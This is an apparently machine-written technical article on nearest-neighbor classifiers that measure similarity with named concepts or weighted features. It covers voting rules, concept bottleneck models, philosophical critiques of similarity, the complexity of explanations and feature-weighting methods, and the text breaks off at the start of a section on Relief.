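# Nearest-neighbor classifiers that measure similarity by named concepts or weighted features

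## Nearest-neighbor voting and the question of what "similar" means

A nearest-neighbor classifier is a machine learning method that gives a new case the label of the known cases most like it. A bank might find the few past loans that most resemble a new application and predict that the applicant will repay if most of those borrowers did. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, where the scholar Alhazen used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognize what they see. In 1967, Cover and Hart proved that, given enough data, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could reach.

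A nearest-neighbor classifier's predictions depend on how it measures similarity. For images and text, it usually compares numbers that a neural network computes for each case, and those numbers have no names. It can instead compare features that people can name, such as an applicant's income, the color of a bird's wing or a bone spur on an X-ray. A person can then check which past cases decided the label and in what ways they resemble the new one.

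### The neighbor vote

The new case is the query, and each labeled example in memory is a stored case. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, a standard tutorial, split the work into finding the neighbors and then using them to pick a label. In full, the procedure runs like this:

1. Store the labeled cases, each as a list of feature values. Rescale numeric features to run from 0 to 1, so that a salary in the thousands does not swamp an age in years.
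2. Measure the distance from the query to every stored case.
3. Keep the *k* closest, where *k* is a small number fixed in advance (usually odd, so that two classes cannot tie).
4. Let those *k* cases vote on the label.

The simplest vote is a head count: the majority label wins. Distance-weighted voting gives closer cases more say. The total for a label $y$ is

$$\text{Vote}(y) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d(q, x_c)^p}\,1(y, y_c)$$

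where $d(q, x_c)$ is the distance from the query to neighbor $c$, and $1(y, y_c)$ equals 1 if that neighbor carries label $y$ and 0 if it does not. The exponent $p$ is normally 1; a larger value shrinks the influence of distant neighbors further.

The choice of voting rule can change the prediction. Suppose the three closest past loans lie at distances 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 from a new application. The borrower in the closest one repaid and the other two defaulted. A majority vote predicts default, two to one. Inverse-distance voting gives "repaid" 1/0.1 = 10 and "default" 1/0.4 + 1/0.5 = 4.5, so it predicts repayment. Cunningham and Delany also describe an exponential rule, in which each neighbor contributes $e^{-d}$. This gives about 0.90 to "repaid" and 1.28 to "default", so it predicts default. Someone has to choose the rule, but anyone can then check the calculation by hand.

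Nearest-neighbor voting also requires choosing *k*. A very small *k* makes the classifier depend too heavily on a few odd cases, while a large one brings in cases that have little to do with the query. The usual remedy is to try several values on held-out data, which the medical review *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies* also suggests.

The method does all its computation when a query arrives, so it is slow when it stores many examples. It is also very sensitive to irrelevant features. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2007), the first edition of Cunningham and Delany's tutorial, explains that every feature adds to the distance, whether or not it is related to the label. Unlike a decision tree, a plain neighbor vote cannot leave out a useless feature.

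Sources differ on how much people still use nearest-neighbor classifiers. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) calls distance-based classifiers a workhorse of science and industry, and often the best available method for tables and other well-designed features. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explanation by example, cites a 2021 survey by the data science competition site Kaggle in which nearest neighbors had no category of their own and "other" came to 3.3%. Both can be right, since Bley and colleagues also count support vector machines as distance-based.

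### Neighbors as an explanation

Nearest-neighbor classification appeals to people who have to justify a decision because the neighbors behind each prediction serve as evidence for it. Chen and Shah note that when a prediction is wrong, a practitioner can look at those neighbors and often see what is wrong with the features or the distance. They consider this vital in fields such as healthcare, where software must meet a heavy burden of proof before it influences high-stakes decisions.

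Similar cases are also often used to explain classifiers that work quite differently, but there they can undercut the prediction. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations of the form "the training set contained 10 individuals identical to this one; 6 of them reoffended". For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical individuals shared the predicted label. This cannot happen with a two-class majority vote and an odd *k*, because the cases shown are the ones whose labels determined the prediction. Dodge thinks explanation by example is generally a bad idea, but concedes that it is at least sound for a neighbor vote, meaning that it contains nothing false about how the classifier reached its answer.

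It is less clear whether explanation by example helps people. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reports that users have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. Dodge collects less favorable results. In two studies, people judged case-based explanations the least fair of four styles, and some participants complained that the cases told them little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. In a third study, by van der Waa and colleagues, examples seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of measuring an explanation's success by how convincing it is. The evidence is also thin. Keane and Kenny reviewed 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user testing.

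The complaint about missing information probably matters most here. A list of neighbors shows which cases the classifier treated as close, but the user has to guess why. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person assumes the color made them similar when the model was responding to the shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argue in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that the system retrieves a case using domain knowledge the user may lack, so the person who needs the explanation may not see why the case is relevant.

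### Embeddings

The guessing gets much harder with neural networks. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the network's internal description of the input. A well-trained network will give similar embeddings to two photographs of the same bird even when they differ in nearly every pixel, which is why people like to search for neighbors among embeddings. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, cites a 2007 system in which Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep network specifically so that a neighbor vote would work well on its output.

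*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs the search at every layer of the network. For each layer, the method finds the training examples whose embeddings lie closest to the query's, then checks whether their labels agree with the network's prediction. Disagreement suggests that the training data do not support the prediction, and Papernot and McDaniel use it to flag inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool the network. They also offer the neighbors as explanations, because each neighbor is an ordinary picture that anyone can look at.

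We can look at the picture of a neighbor, but we can't readily interpret the distance that selected it. An embedding may have hundreds of coordinates, and training gives none of them a name. We can calculate that coordinate 417 contributed a tenth of the distance between two birds, but that doesn't tell us how the birds differ. Geometry also gives us little reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. Rotating the whole embedding space changes every coordinate but keeps every straight-line distance the same, so the neighbors and the vote stay the same too. Even if one coordinate happened to track wing color, the distance would not depend on its doing so.

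### Case-based reasoning

In an older tradition, people chose the features themselves. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the field its standard description, a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain the result for next time. In their example, a patient reminds a physician of another patient from two weeks before. They add that the reminder is useful, assuming it was prompted by important symptoms rather than something like hair color.

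The early systems had that judgment built in by hand. Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, from 1983, answered questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, and it indexed its cases with a small fixed vocabulary. PROTOS, a classification system from the University of Texas, gave features different degrees of importance. When a user entered a new feature, the system prompted them to explain how it related to the existing ones. HYPO's designers grouped legal precedents under dimensions specific to the law.

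Neighbor voting is a simpler version of what these programs do. Aamodt and Plaza would not call a labeled list of feature values a typical case, because they expect a case to have more internal structure and the system to adapt old solutions to new circumstances. Neighbor voting only retrieves cases and reuses their labels. It can still follow the tradition of describing cases in terms that a specialist would recognize.

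Using recognizable features does not by itself make a similarity measure easy to build or explain. In *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, Bach and Mork (2021) report that, while building health applications with public health researchers, they found it hard to turn the specialists' unspoken knowledge into a similarity measure. They also observe that the finished measure ranks the cases but does not necessarily show which features put a case high or low. Bley and colleagues treat explaining similarity as a research problem in its own right, even for tables whose columns all have names. Part of the difficulty is that the vote depends on how distances to the two classes compare. With *k* = 3 and two classes, the label goes to the class whose *second*-closest stored case is nearer to the query, so an explanation has to identify which features make the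 query nearer to one class than to the other. This requires splitting the distance into one part per feature.

### Concepts and concept bottleneck models

Case-based reasoning suited problems where somebody could type in the features, but a photograph doesn't come with features such as "webbed feet" already recorded. A property that people can name and recognize, like this one, is a concept, and the set of concepts a system uses to describe its cases is its vocabulary. A concept is an attribute when a person has recorded its value, either for one case or for a whole class.

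*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used both sorts of attribute. Radiologists had graded each knee X-ray on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The annotations for photographs of 200 bird species were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

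Nobody will annotate each new photograph by hand, so a model has to predict the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts, then predicts the label from them alone. Koh and colleagues write it as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the raw input $x$ into concept values and $f$ turns those values into a label. Because the label depends only on the concept values, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the prediction changes. The approach resembles designing features by hand, except that a neural network learns the function for each feature from examples, where programmers used to write it.

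In Koh and colleagues' models, $f$ was a logistic regression for the birds and a small neural network for the X-rays, but it could also be a neighbor vote. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) partly does this by comparing the predicted concepts with one yes-or-no prototype per class and picking the class with the closest prototype. Each concept's mismatch is a separate term in the distance, so a user can inspect it. However, a prototype summarizes a class and is not a real case that a user could look up.

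### Extractor, distance, vote

Together, these pieces form a three-stage pipeline. A concept extractor turns the raw input into named values, a distance function compares them with the values for each stored case, and the closest cases vote. Designs differ in how much of this pipeline a person can read.

| Design | Extractor | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote on embeddings | Unreadable, and so is its output | Unreadable | Readable vote |
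| Neighbor vote on recorded features, such as a loan file | None needed; people enter the values | Readable if it splits by feature | Readable vote |
| Neighbor vote on predicted concepts | Named output from an unreadable network | Readable if it splits by concept | Readable vote |
| Concept bottleneck model with a linear final step | Named output from an unreadable network | None | Readable weights, but no past cases to show |

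People can read the vote in every design that has one, so the argument for named concepts depends on the middle stage. But most experiments on concepts used models like those in the last row, or models with a small neural network as the final step, so their results apply to a neighbor vote only where the reasons for those results also apply.

Limiting a classifier to named concepts can reduce its accuracy, because a vocabulary always leaves something out. Dodge shows how an omission can change which neighbor is nearest. Three stored cases lie around a query in two dimensions, with A closest, then B, then C. Removing one dimension makes B the closest, and removing the other instead makes it C. On real data, the effect on accuracy varies. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models did at least as well as an ordinary network on the X-rays and somewhat worse on the birds.

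Another question is whether the named values contain only what their names suggest. A predicted concept is often a score rather than a yes or no, and the score can carry information about the input that the true concept value would not. In a neighbor vote, this leakage would mean that two birds count as close "in wing color" partly for reasons unrelated to wings.

The extractor is also a problem, because it is usually a neural network as hard to interpret as the one it was meant to replace. Annotation only partly determines what it measures, since people can disagree about whether a concept is present in an image, as *Clarity* (2026) notes. Many recent systems skip annotation and score each concept by how well its name matches the image, according to a model trained on pictures and text. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) observes that such models entangle related concepts, so their scores rise together.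 If so, we can break a distance down by concept and still not know what each concept's score measures.

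## Distances that split into named parts

The simplest way to get one part per feature is to build the distance as a sum in the first place. An inspectable distance has this form:

$$d(q,c)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\delta_i(q_i,c_i)$$

Here $q_i$ and $c_i$ are the values of feature $i$ in the query and in the stored case. The function $\delta_i$ gives the difference between them, and the nonnegative feature weight $w_i$ sets how much that difference adds to the distance. The distance is the sum of these terms, each of which belongs to one named concept or feature.

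The right $\delta_i$ depends on the kind of feature:

- For a yes/no concept, such as webbed feet, it is 0 if the two cases agree and 1 if they differ.
- For a categorical feature, such as beak shape, the same rule works. It treats every mismatch as equally large, so a hooked beak is as far from a curved one as from a flat one.
- For a numeric feature, such as age, it is the absolute difference $|q_i-c_i|$ divided by the feature's range in the stored cases, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

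Some designs square the numeric differences instead. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of these squares, so the squared distance splits into parts but the distance doesn't. Taking the root doesn't change the order of the stored cases, so a majority vote gives the same result with either. In a vote weighted by inverse distance, taking the root may change the result, because $1/d$ and $1/d^2$ give different totals.

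### How scaling changes the weights

A feature's units act as a second weight that doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a bank compares loan applicants with past borrowers by age and income, with a weight of 1 on each. One applicant is 30 years old and earns \$50,000. One past borrower was 50 and earned \$51,000, and another was 31 and earned \$55,000. If the bank records income in dollars, the distances are 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 and 1 + 5,000 = 5,001, so the 50-year-old is nearer. If it records income in thousands of dollars and keeps the same weights, the distances are 20 + 1 = 21 and 1 + 5 = 6, so the 31-year-old is nearer.

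Dividing by the range removes this dependence on units, but the range depends on which cases are in memory. If incomes run from \$20,000 to \$220,000, adding one borrower who earns \$2.02 million makes the range ten times wider and cuts the effect of income differences among the other borrowers to a tenth. A common alternative is to divide by the standard deviation, which a single extreme case usually distorts less. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) standardized their numeric features and replaced each categorical feature with one yes/no feature per category. With color split this way, a red bird and a blue bird differ on both "red" and "blue", so a color mismatch counts twice unless each color feature gets half the weight.

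Even a yes/no concept, which has no units, can have much less influence than its weight suggests. If a concept applies to half of all birds, two birds picked at random differ on it 50% of the time. If it applies to only 1%, they differ about 2% of the time. With equal weights, the common concept therefore contributes about 25 times as much to the average distance. This may be fine, since a rare concept can still be decisive in the few cases where it appears, but we can't judge a feature's overall influence from its weight alone.

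### Three birds

A small example shows what the weights do. The vocabulary has three concepts, and each bird is a list of ones for yes and zeros for no.

| | Yellow belly | Hooked beak | Webbed feet | Distance with weights (3, 1, 1) | Distance with weights (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Stored bird A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stored bird B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Bird A differs from the query only in its webbed feet, and bird B only in lacking a yellow belly. With weights of 3 for yellow belly, 1 for hooked beak and 1 for webbed feet, A is nearer, at a distance of 1 against B's 3. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, B is nearer by the same margin. The concept values are identical in both calculations, so someone who disagrees with the choice of neighbor knows to dispute whether belly color should count for more than feet. The weight on hooked beaks makes no difference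 because none of the three birds has one.

### Shared and distinctive features

The query and bird A both have a yellow belly, yet that match adds nothing to the calculation. An inspectable distance counts only differences. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the alternative, in which shared features count in their own right. In the contrast model of Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, each object is a set of features. If $Q$ and $C$ are the feature sets of the query and the stored case, their similarity is

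$$S(q,c)=\theta f(Q\cap C)-\alpha f(Q\setminus C)-\beta f(C\setminus Q)$$

The first term covers the features that the query and the stored case share, the second covers those that only the query has, and the third covers those that only the stored case has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each group matters.

The weighted sum is a special case. When $\theta=0$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, $S$ depends only on the distinctive features. If $f$ is also additive over separate features, then $-S$ is the inspectable distance for yes/no concepts. Tversky treats this additivity as an extra assumption that does not follow from the rest of the model. The model can also handle numeric features. For example, Tversky represents tones of increasing loudness as nested sets, where each louder tone has all the features of the quieter ones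 and some more.

Counting shared features can change the nearest neighbor. Bird B was nearer under the weights (1, 1, 3). With the same weights, $\theta=3$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, bird A scores 3 − 3 = 0 and bird B scores −1, so A is more similar. The score still splits by concept, and A's has a positive part for the shared belly and a negative part for the feet.

Counting shared absences as agreement matters most when the vocabulary is large and most concepts are absent from most cases. Suppose there are 300 equally weighted concepts, and distance is the number of concepts present in only one of two images. Two sparse images with three concepts each and none in common have a distance of 6. Two richer images with 20 concepts each, 15 of them shared, have a distance of 10. The sparse pair is closer even though its images share no concepts. Tversky's ratio model avoids this by dividing the number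 of shared features by the number present in either image, which gives the sparse pair a similarity of 0 and the rich pair 15/25 = 0.6. But every feature then affects the denominator, so the similarity no longer splits neatly into one part per feature.

Tversky also objected that people's judgments of similarity don't behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that if two things are both close to a third, they can't be very far from each other. Tversky doubted that similarity works this way. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

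A neighbor vote needs neither property, since it only ranks stored cases by their distance from one query. Asymmetry might even help. If the query is a photograph of a swimming bird, its feet are under water, so it would make sense to penalize webbed feet that appear only in the stored case less than a yellow belly that appears only in the query. Setting $\beta$ below $\alpha$ does this, and the score still splits by concept.

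### Similar in what respect?

All of these formulas start from a list of features that somebody has already chosen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that judgments of similarity depend mostly on this choice. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argues that we learn very little from being told that two things are similar until we know in what respects, and that the word "similar" is redundant once we do. For example, saying that two birds are similar in having webbed feet only means that both have webbed feet.

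Goodman supports this with a counting argument. Suppose we measure similarity without choosing any respects, by counting every property that two things share. Treat a property as the set of things that have it. In a universe of $n$ things, any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ sets, so every pair shares the same number of properties. Every pair also differs in the same number of properties, because exactly $2^{n-1}$ sets contain one member of the pair but not the other. An unweighted distance over a complete vocabulary would therefore put all birds at the same distance from one another, and it can place some birds nearer than others only if the vocabulary leaves properties out.

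Goodman argues that the importance of a property changes with context and interest, so counting only the important properties, or weighting them, does not give a single measure of similarity. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Each would need a different set of feature weights, and none of these sets would be the correct one for baggage in general.

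*On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance and independently of context. For instance, to record that two birds both have a hooked beak, someone must already have judged the two beaks to be alike enough.

In *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), the philosopher Michael Morreau accepts that things can be more or less similar in particular respects, but denies that we can combine these similarities into an overall one. Suppose we rank Alfie, Bozo and Coco from most to least similar to you in three respects. The order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in the first respect, Bozo, Coco, Alfie in the second, and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in the third. If we go by the majority of respects, Alfie is more like you than Bozo, Bozo more than Coco, and Coco more than Alfie, which is incoherent. We could instead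 rank the respects by importance and use the lesser ones only to break ties, but then the top respect becomes what Morreau calls a dictator, because no amount of similarity in other respects can make up for a difference in it. He adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems to argue that any overall similarity that depends only on similarities in several respects must have a dictator.

A weighted sum avoids the cycle by fixing how much each concept counts relative to the others. With weights (3, 1, 1), a mismatch in belly color adds three times as much distance as a mismatch in feet. These weights make belly color a dictator. A stored bird that matches the query's belly is at most 2 away and one that doesn't is at least 3 away, so beak and feet only break ties. Weights of (2, 2, 1) have no dictator, because mismatches in any two concepts outweigh a mismatch in the third.

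Morreau would still ask what makes one set of weights correct, since he thinks that similarities in different respects have no common measure even when we can put numbers on each. A nearest-neighbor classifier only needs weights that place cases with the same label close together. The methods for setting weights mostly aim for this, so the similarity they produce is specific to one task.

The methods for setting weights are mostly designed with that aim, so they measure similarity for one task, which is enough for a vote among neighbors.

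### Distances that mix features

Some distances have weights and named features but still don't split by feature. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which replaces the list of weights with a square table of numbers, $M$. If $\Delta_i=q_i-c_i$ is the difference in feature $i$, then

$$d^2(q,c)=\sum_i M_{ii}\Delta_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

The first sum uses the numbers on the table's diagonal and is a weighted sum of squares. The second uses the off-diagonal numbers, each for a pair of features. If these numbers are all zero, the metric is diagonal and we can inspect it like any other weighted sum.

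A bird C with webbed feet and no yellow belly, (0, 0, 1), illustrates the effect of the off-diagonal terms. It differs from the query in belly and feet, so with diagonal weights (3, 1, 1) its squared distance is 3 + 1 = 4. If the off-diagonal number for belly and feet is 1, the differences of +1 and −1 add a term of 2 × 1 × (1) × (−1) = −2, and the squared distance falls to 2. Bird B, which differs only in its belly, stays at 3. C is now nearer than B even though it has the same mismatch and one more. We could assign half of the −2 to the belly and half to the feet, but that split would be a convention.

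People accept this loss of clarity because mixing can correct for concepts that overlap. Suppose a vocabulary contains both "yellow belly" and "yellow underside", which nearly always occur together. With weights (1, 1, 1.5) on the original three concepts, bird B is at distance 1 from the query and bird A is at 1.5. Adding "yellow underside" with a weight of 1 counts the same difference twice. B moves to 2 while A stays at 1.5, so A becomes the nearest neighbor. Each part of the sum is still correct, but a reader who sees two separate reasons will overestimate how much B differs from the query.

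The standard Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the inverse of the features' covariance matrix as $M$. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a difference of 1 in both gives a squared distance of 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05, whereas a plain sum of squared differences would give 2. The two near-duplicates therefore count as roughly one feature, but the distance now includes a term that depends on both and can't be assigned to either one alone.

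Designers can handle duplicate features without giving up the names. Vascotto and colleagues removed highly correlated features before training, and a designer could also merge the duplicates or divide one weight between them. Removal loses information about the few birds in which the two features differ. This loss is often acceptable, but someone has to look for the duplicates, because the formula for an inspectable distance doesn't prevent them.

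### Concepts found after the fact

It is also possible to keep an embedding distance and explain it with concepts afterward. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, do this for pairs of images. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary. Each direction serves as a concept.
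2. Subtract one concept's share from the first image's embedding and record how much the similarity changes. Do the same for the second image.
3. Add the two changes to get the concept's importance for that pair.

Each concept starts with only a number, and people name it by looking at the image patches that activate it most. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was number 1184, whose patches showed stripes.

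Roberts and colleagues tested whether these importances carry the information in the original similarity score. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the score from the importances of 1,500 concepts, using 3,000 pairs of images and six vision models. On held-out pairs, the regression explained 94% of the variation in cosine similarity and 87% of the variation in straight-line distance. A gradient-based method explained 74% and 63%. With 2,000 concepts, however, the regression did far worse than guessing the average score. It probably overfit, since it had only 2,400 training pairs.

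A good regression fit is a much weaker result than an exact sum. Roberts and colleagues prove that the importances add up to exactly twice the similarity if the similarity is a dot product and the dictionary rebuilds every embedding perfectly. Neither condition holds in general, because the dictionary only approximates the embeddings, and cosine similarity and straight-line distance are not plain dot products.

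The importances can also be hard to interpret. In one test, a collage containing a truck became less similar to a second collage when the researchers removed the truck concept. The second collage had no truck, but it did have a car, which has wheels and windows like a truck. In an inspectable distance, a concept that only one case has can never bring the two cases closer. Another concept, which affected the similarity of clothes, seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background.

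The bigger difference is that the concept values and weights in an inspectable distance determine the neighbors. Changing the weight on stripes changes which shirts are nearest, and the explanation changes with it. When the explanation is added afterward, the embedding has already determined the neighbors, and the concepts may explain them incompletely. However, the approach of Roberts and colleagues works on existing systems and needs no vocabulary in advance.

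### Too many parts to read

An exact sum can still be too long to be useful. If there are 300 concepts with similar weights and the nearest stored case differs from the query in 40 of them, the five largest contributions make up only about an eighth of the distance, and no short list will convey the rest. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) make this point about neighbor votes in general, arguing that showing people the neighbors is impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features of unclear importance.

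Comparing the two stored cases directly helps somewhat. Any concept on which they agree contributes equally to both distances and can be ignored, which leaves only a short list if they agree on most concepts. But if they differ from the query on separate concepts, there may be as many as 82 contributions to read, even though the two distances differ by only 2.

### From one distance to the vote

The three birds show why we need this comparison even when the vocabulary is tiny. With weights (3, 1, 1) and *k* = 1, bird A decides the label. Its distance from the query is 1, all of it from webbed feet. But webbed feet are the one respect in which A is a *poor* match. A wins because of its yellow belly, which contributes nothing to its distance. The belly appears only when we subtract A's distance from B's, concept by concept:

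| | Yellow belly | Hooked beak | Webbed feet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Distance to A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | +3 | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The explanation also depends on which other cases are in memory. If we add a bird D of the same species as B, with all three concepts (1, 1, 1), its distance from the query is 2, so it replaces B as the closest rival. A and D both have a yellow belly and webbed feet, so A's entire lead over D comes from the hooked beak. The beak now explains the label instead of the belly, even though bird A, the query and the distance between them are unchanged.

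Vascotto and colleagues turn this kind of subtraction into a general method. They take several of the nearest stored cases with the predicted label and the same number with the other label. For each feature, they average the input's differences from the cases in each group, then subtract the predicted-label average from the other-label average. A positive result means the feature favors the predicted label. Averaging makes the explanation depend on more than one rival, but it may include cases that had no effect on the vote. In tests on five datasets, these explanations were on average less stable under small changes to the input than those the researchers produced for random forests and neural networks.

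For straight-line distance, Bley and colleagues rewrite the nearest-neighbor vote exactly as a three-layer network. The first layer has one unit for each pair of stored cases with opposite labels, and the unit computes which of the two is nearer to the query and by how much. The next two layers pick out the pair that decides the vote. With 500 stored cases of each label, the first layer has 250,000 units, but the explanation takes only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions if the sums are rearranged.

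The network reproduces the vote exactly, but the feature scores derived from it depend on some choices. Bley and colleagues spread the credit over a band of cases around the deciding pair and measure each feature against an adjustable reference point. Two analysts with different settings could therefore get different scores for the same vote.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Barceló and colleagues study two exactly defined kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the query, preferably as close to the original as possible, that gets a different label.

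With birds A, B and D in memory and weights (3, 1, 1), the query's yellow belly and lack of a hooked beak are together a sufficient reason for A's label, whether or not the bird has webbed feet. The closest counterfactual is the same bird with a hooked beak, for which D is the nearest stored case. Both explanations take every rival into account and fit in a sentence. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a classifier labels an image of a handwritten digit as a 4, and changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the label to 9.

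Barceló and colleagues prove how hard it is to find these explanations for three distances and an odd number of neighbors *k*. For the problems they classify as NP-hard, NP-complete or coNP-complete, no known algorithm is fast on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

| Task | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute differences | Number of yes/no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
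| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Fast for any fixed *k* | Fast for *k* = 1, coNP-complete for *k* ≥ 3 | Fast for *k* = 1, coNP-complete for *k* ≥ 3 |
| Find the closest counterfactual | Fast for any fixed *k* | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When it is fast to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, an easy method can find one with no unnecessary features. The method starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee. The result may not be the smallest sufficient reason, since a different one might use one feature where this one uses two.

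The closest counterfactual is easier to find with straight-line distance because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface. Flat surfaces therefore bound the region in which each label wins, and standard optimization methods can search it quickly. With a sum of absolute differences, the boundary bends, and the search resembles the knapsack problem. Each possible change to a feature adds to the total distance, which is limited, and shifts the comparison by some amount. The task is to find a combination of changes that flips the label within that limit. Barceló and colleagues show that this is hard even with one stored case per label. The search with straight-line distance is fast only for small *k*, since its running time grows exponentially with *k*.

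The two harder columns correspond most directly to an inspectable distance. When every weight equals 1, the weighted sum is the number of mismatches for yes/no concepts and the sum of absolute differences for numeric features. If a designer squares the numeric differences, the easier column applies, because multiplying each feature by the square root of its weight turns the weighted sum into an ordinary squared straight-line distance. This doesn't help with yes/no concepts, because a search that treats them as numbers may return a bird with a value of 0.4 for "hooked beak", which makes sense only if the classifier uses soft concept values.

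These results concern the worst case, and ordinary problems are often manageable. For *k* = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases. Small vocabularies are easier still, because twenty yes/no concepts allow only about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all.

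## Where the feature weights come from

In the bird examples, changing the weights from (3, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 3) changed which stored bird was nearest. A real vocabulary needs a weight for every feature. A specialist can set the weights by judgment, a formula can compute them from the data, or a training procedure can adjust them until the neighbor vote makes fewer mistakes. The method affects both accuracy and what a weight means to someone who reads it in an explanation.

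Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri (1997), in *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods*, classify the methods along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Source of the weights | *Preset* methods apply a formula without checking how well the classifier does; *performance* methods use feedback from classification |
| Possible values | Any number, or only 0 and 1, which amounts to selecting features |
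| Features | As given, or transformed into new ones |
| Scope | *Global* weights apply everywhere; *local* weights vary from case to case or region to region |
| Knowledge | With or without expertise about the subject |

In experiments by Wettschereck and colleagues, performance methods needed less data preparation, coped better with features that matter only in combination, and generally learned good weights from fewer examples. They also found that continuous weights tend to beat feature selection when some features are useful but less important than others. According to Prinn's slides, which summarize the survey and share its title, the tests covered 14 datasets, 10 of them under controlled conditions.

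### Weights set by experts

The oldest way to set feature weights is to ask an expert. The CBR Shell, a case-based reasoning tool from the Edinburgh institute AIAI, lets users enter the weights or have an optimizer set them. The advantage of asking an expert is that they can give a reason for each weight.

Stahl and Gabel (2006) argue, however, that in many applications feature weights encode only a small part of what experts know about similarity. For example, a doctor may know that a rise in resting heart rate from 60 to 70 is harmless but a rise from 100 to 110 is not. A single weight on heart rate can't express this because it multiplies both differences by the same number, so the doctor would have to change the difference function $\delta_i$ instead. Weights also apply to rescaled differences, so an expert who wants one feature to count twice as much as another has to know how both were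 scaled.

Experts may not know which features should take priority. This is one reason Gould and Toni (2025) give in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* for learning feature importance automatically. Their classifier resolves a debate between stored cases instead of taking a vote among neighbors, but the problem of setting priorities is the same. An earlier version required users to state their preferences among features by hand. In a medical application, preferences based on clinical knowledge improved performance, so expert judgment can help where it exists.

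### Mutual information

A filter scores each feature before any classification takes place. A common score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature tells us about the label:

$$MI(x;y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If the feature and the label are independent, then $p(x,y)=p(x)p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. The score is quick to compute and easy to explain, but it measures each feature separately.

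Suppose every bird of species X has either a yellow belly or a hooked beak but not both, while every bird of species Y has both or neither. Webbed feet are irrelevant. The data contain eight birds, one for each combination of the three concepts. Half the birds of each species have a yellow belly and half have a hooked beak, so neither feature alone helps predict the species and both score zero, although together they determine it. This is a small version of the parity task, on which Prinn reports that performance methods were more accurate than preset ones.

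The preset methods in the survey also had difficulty with numeric features, which they first had to cut into bins. On a task where the label followed a sine wave, these methods performed poorly because the bins were badly placed. After Wettschereck and colleagues corrected the bins, the same methods did far better than a plain neighbor vote.

### Relief

Relief is a family of methods that look at how features behave among neighbors. The original algorithm works as follows:

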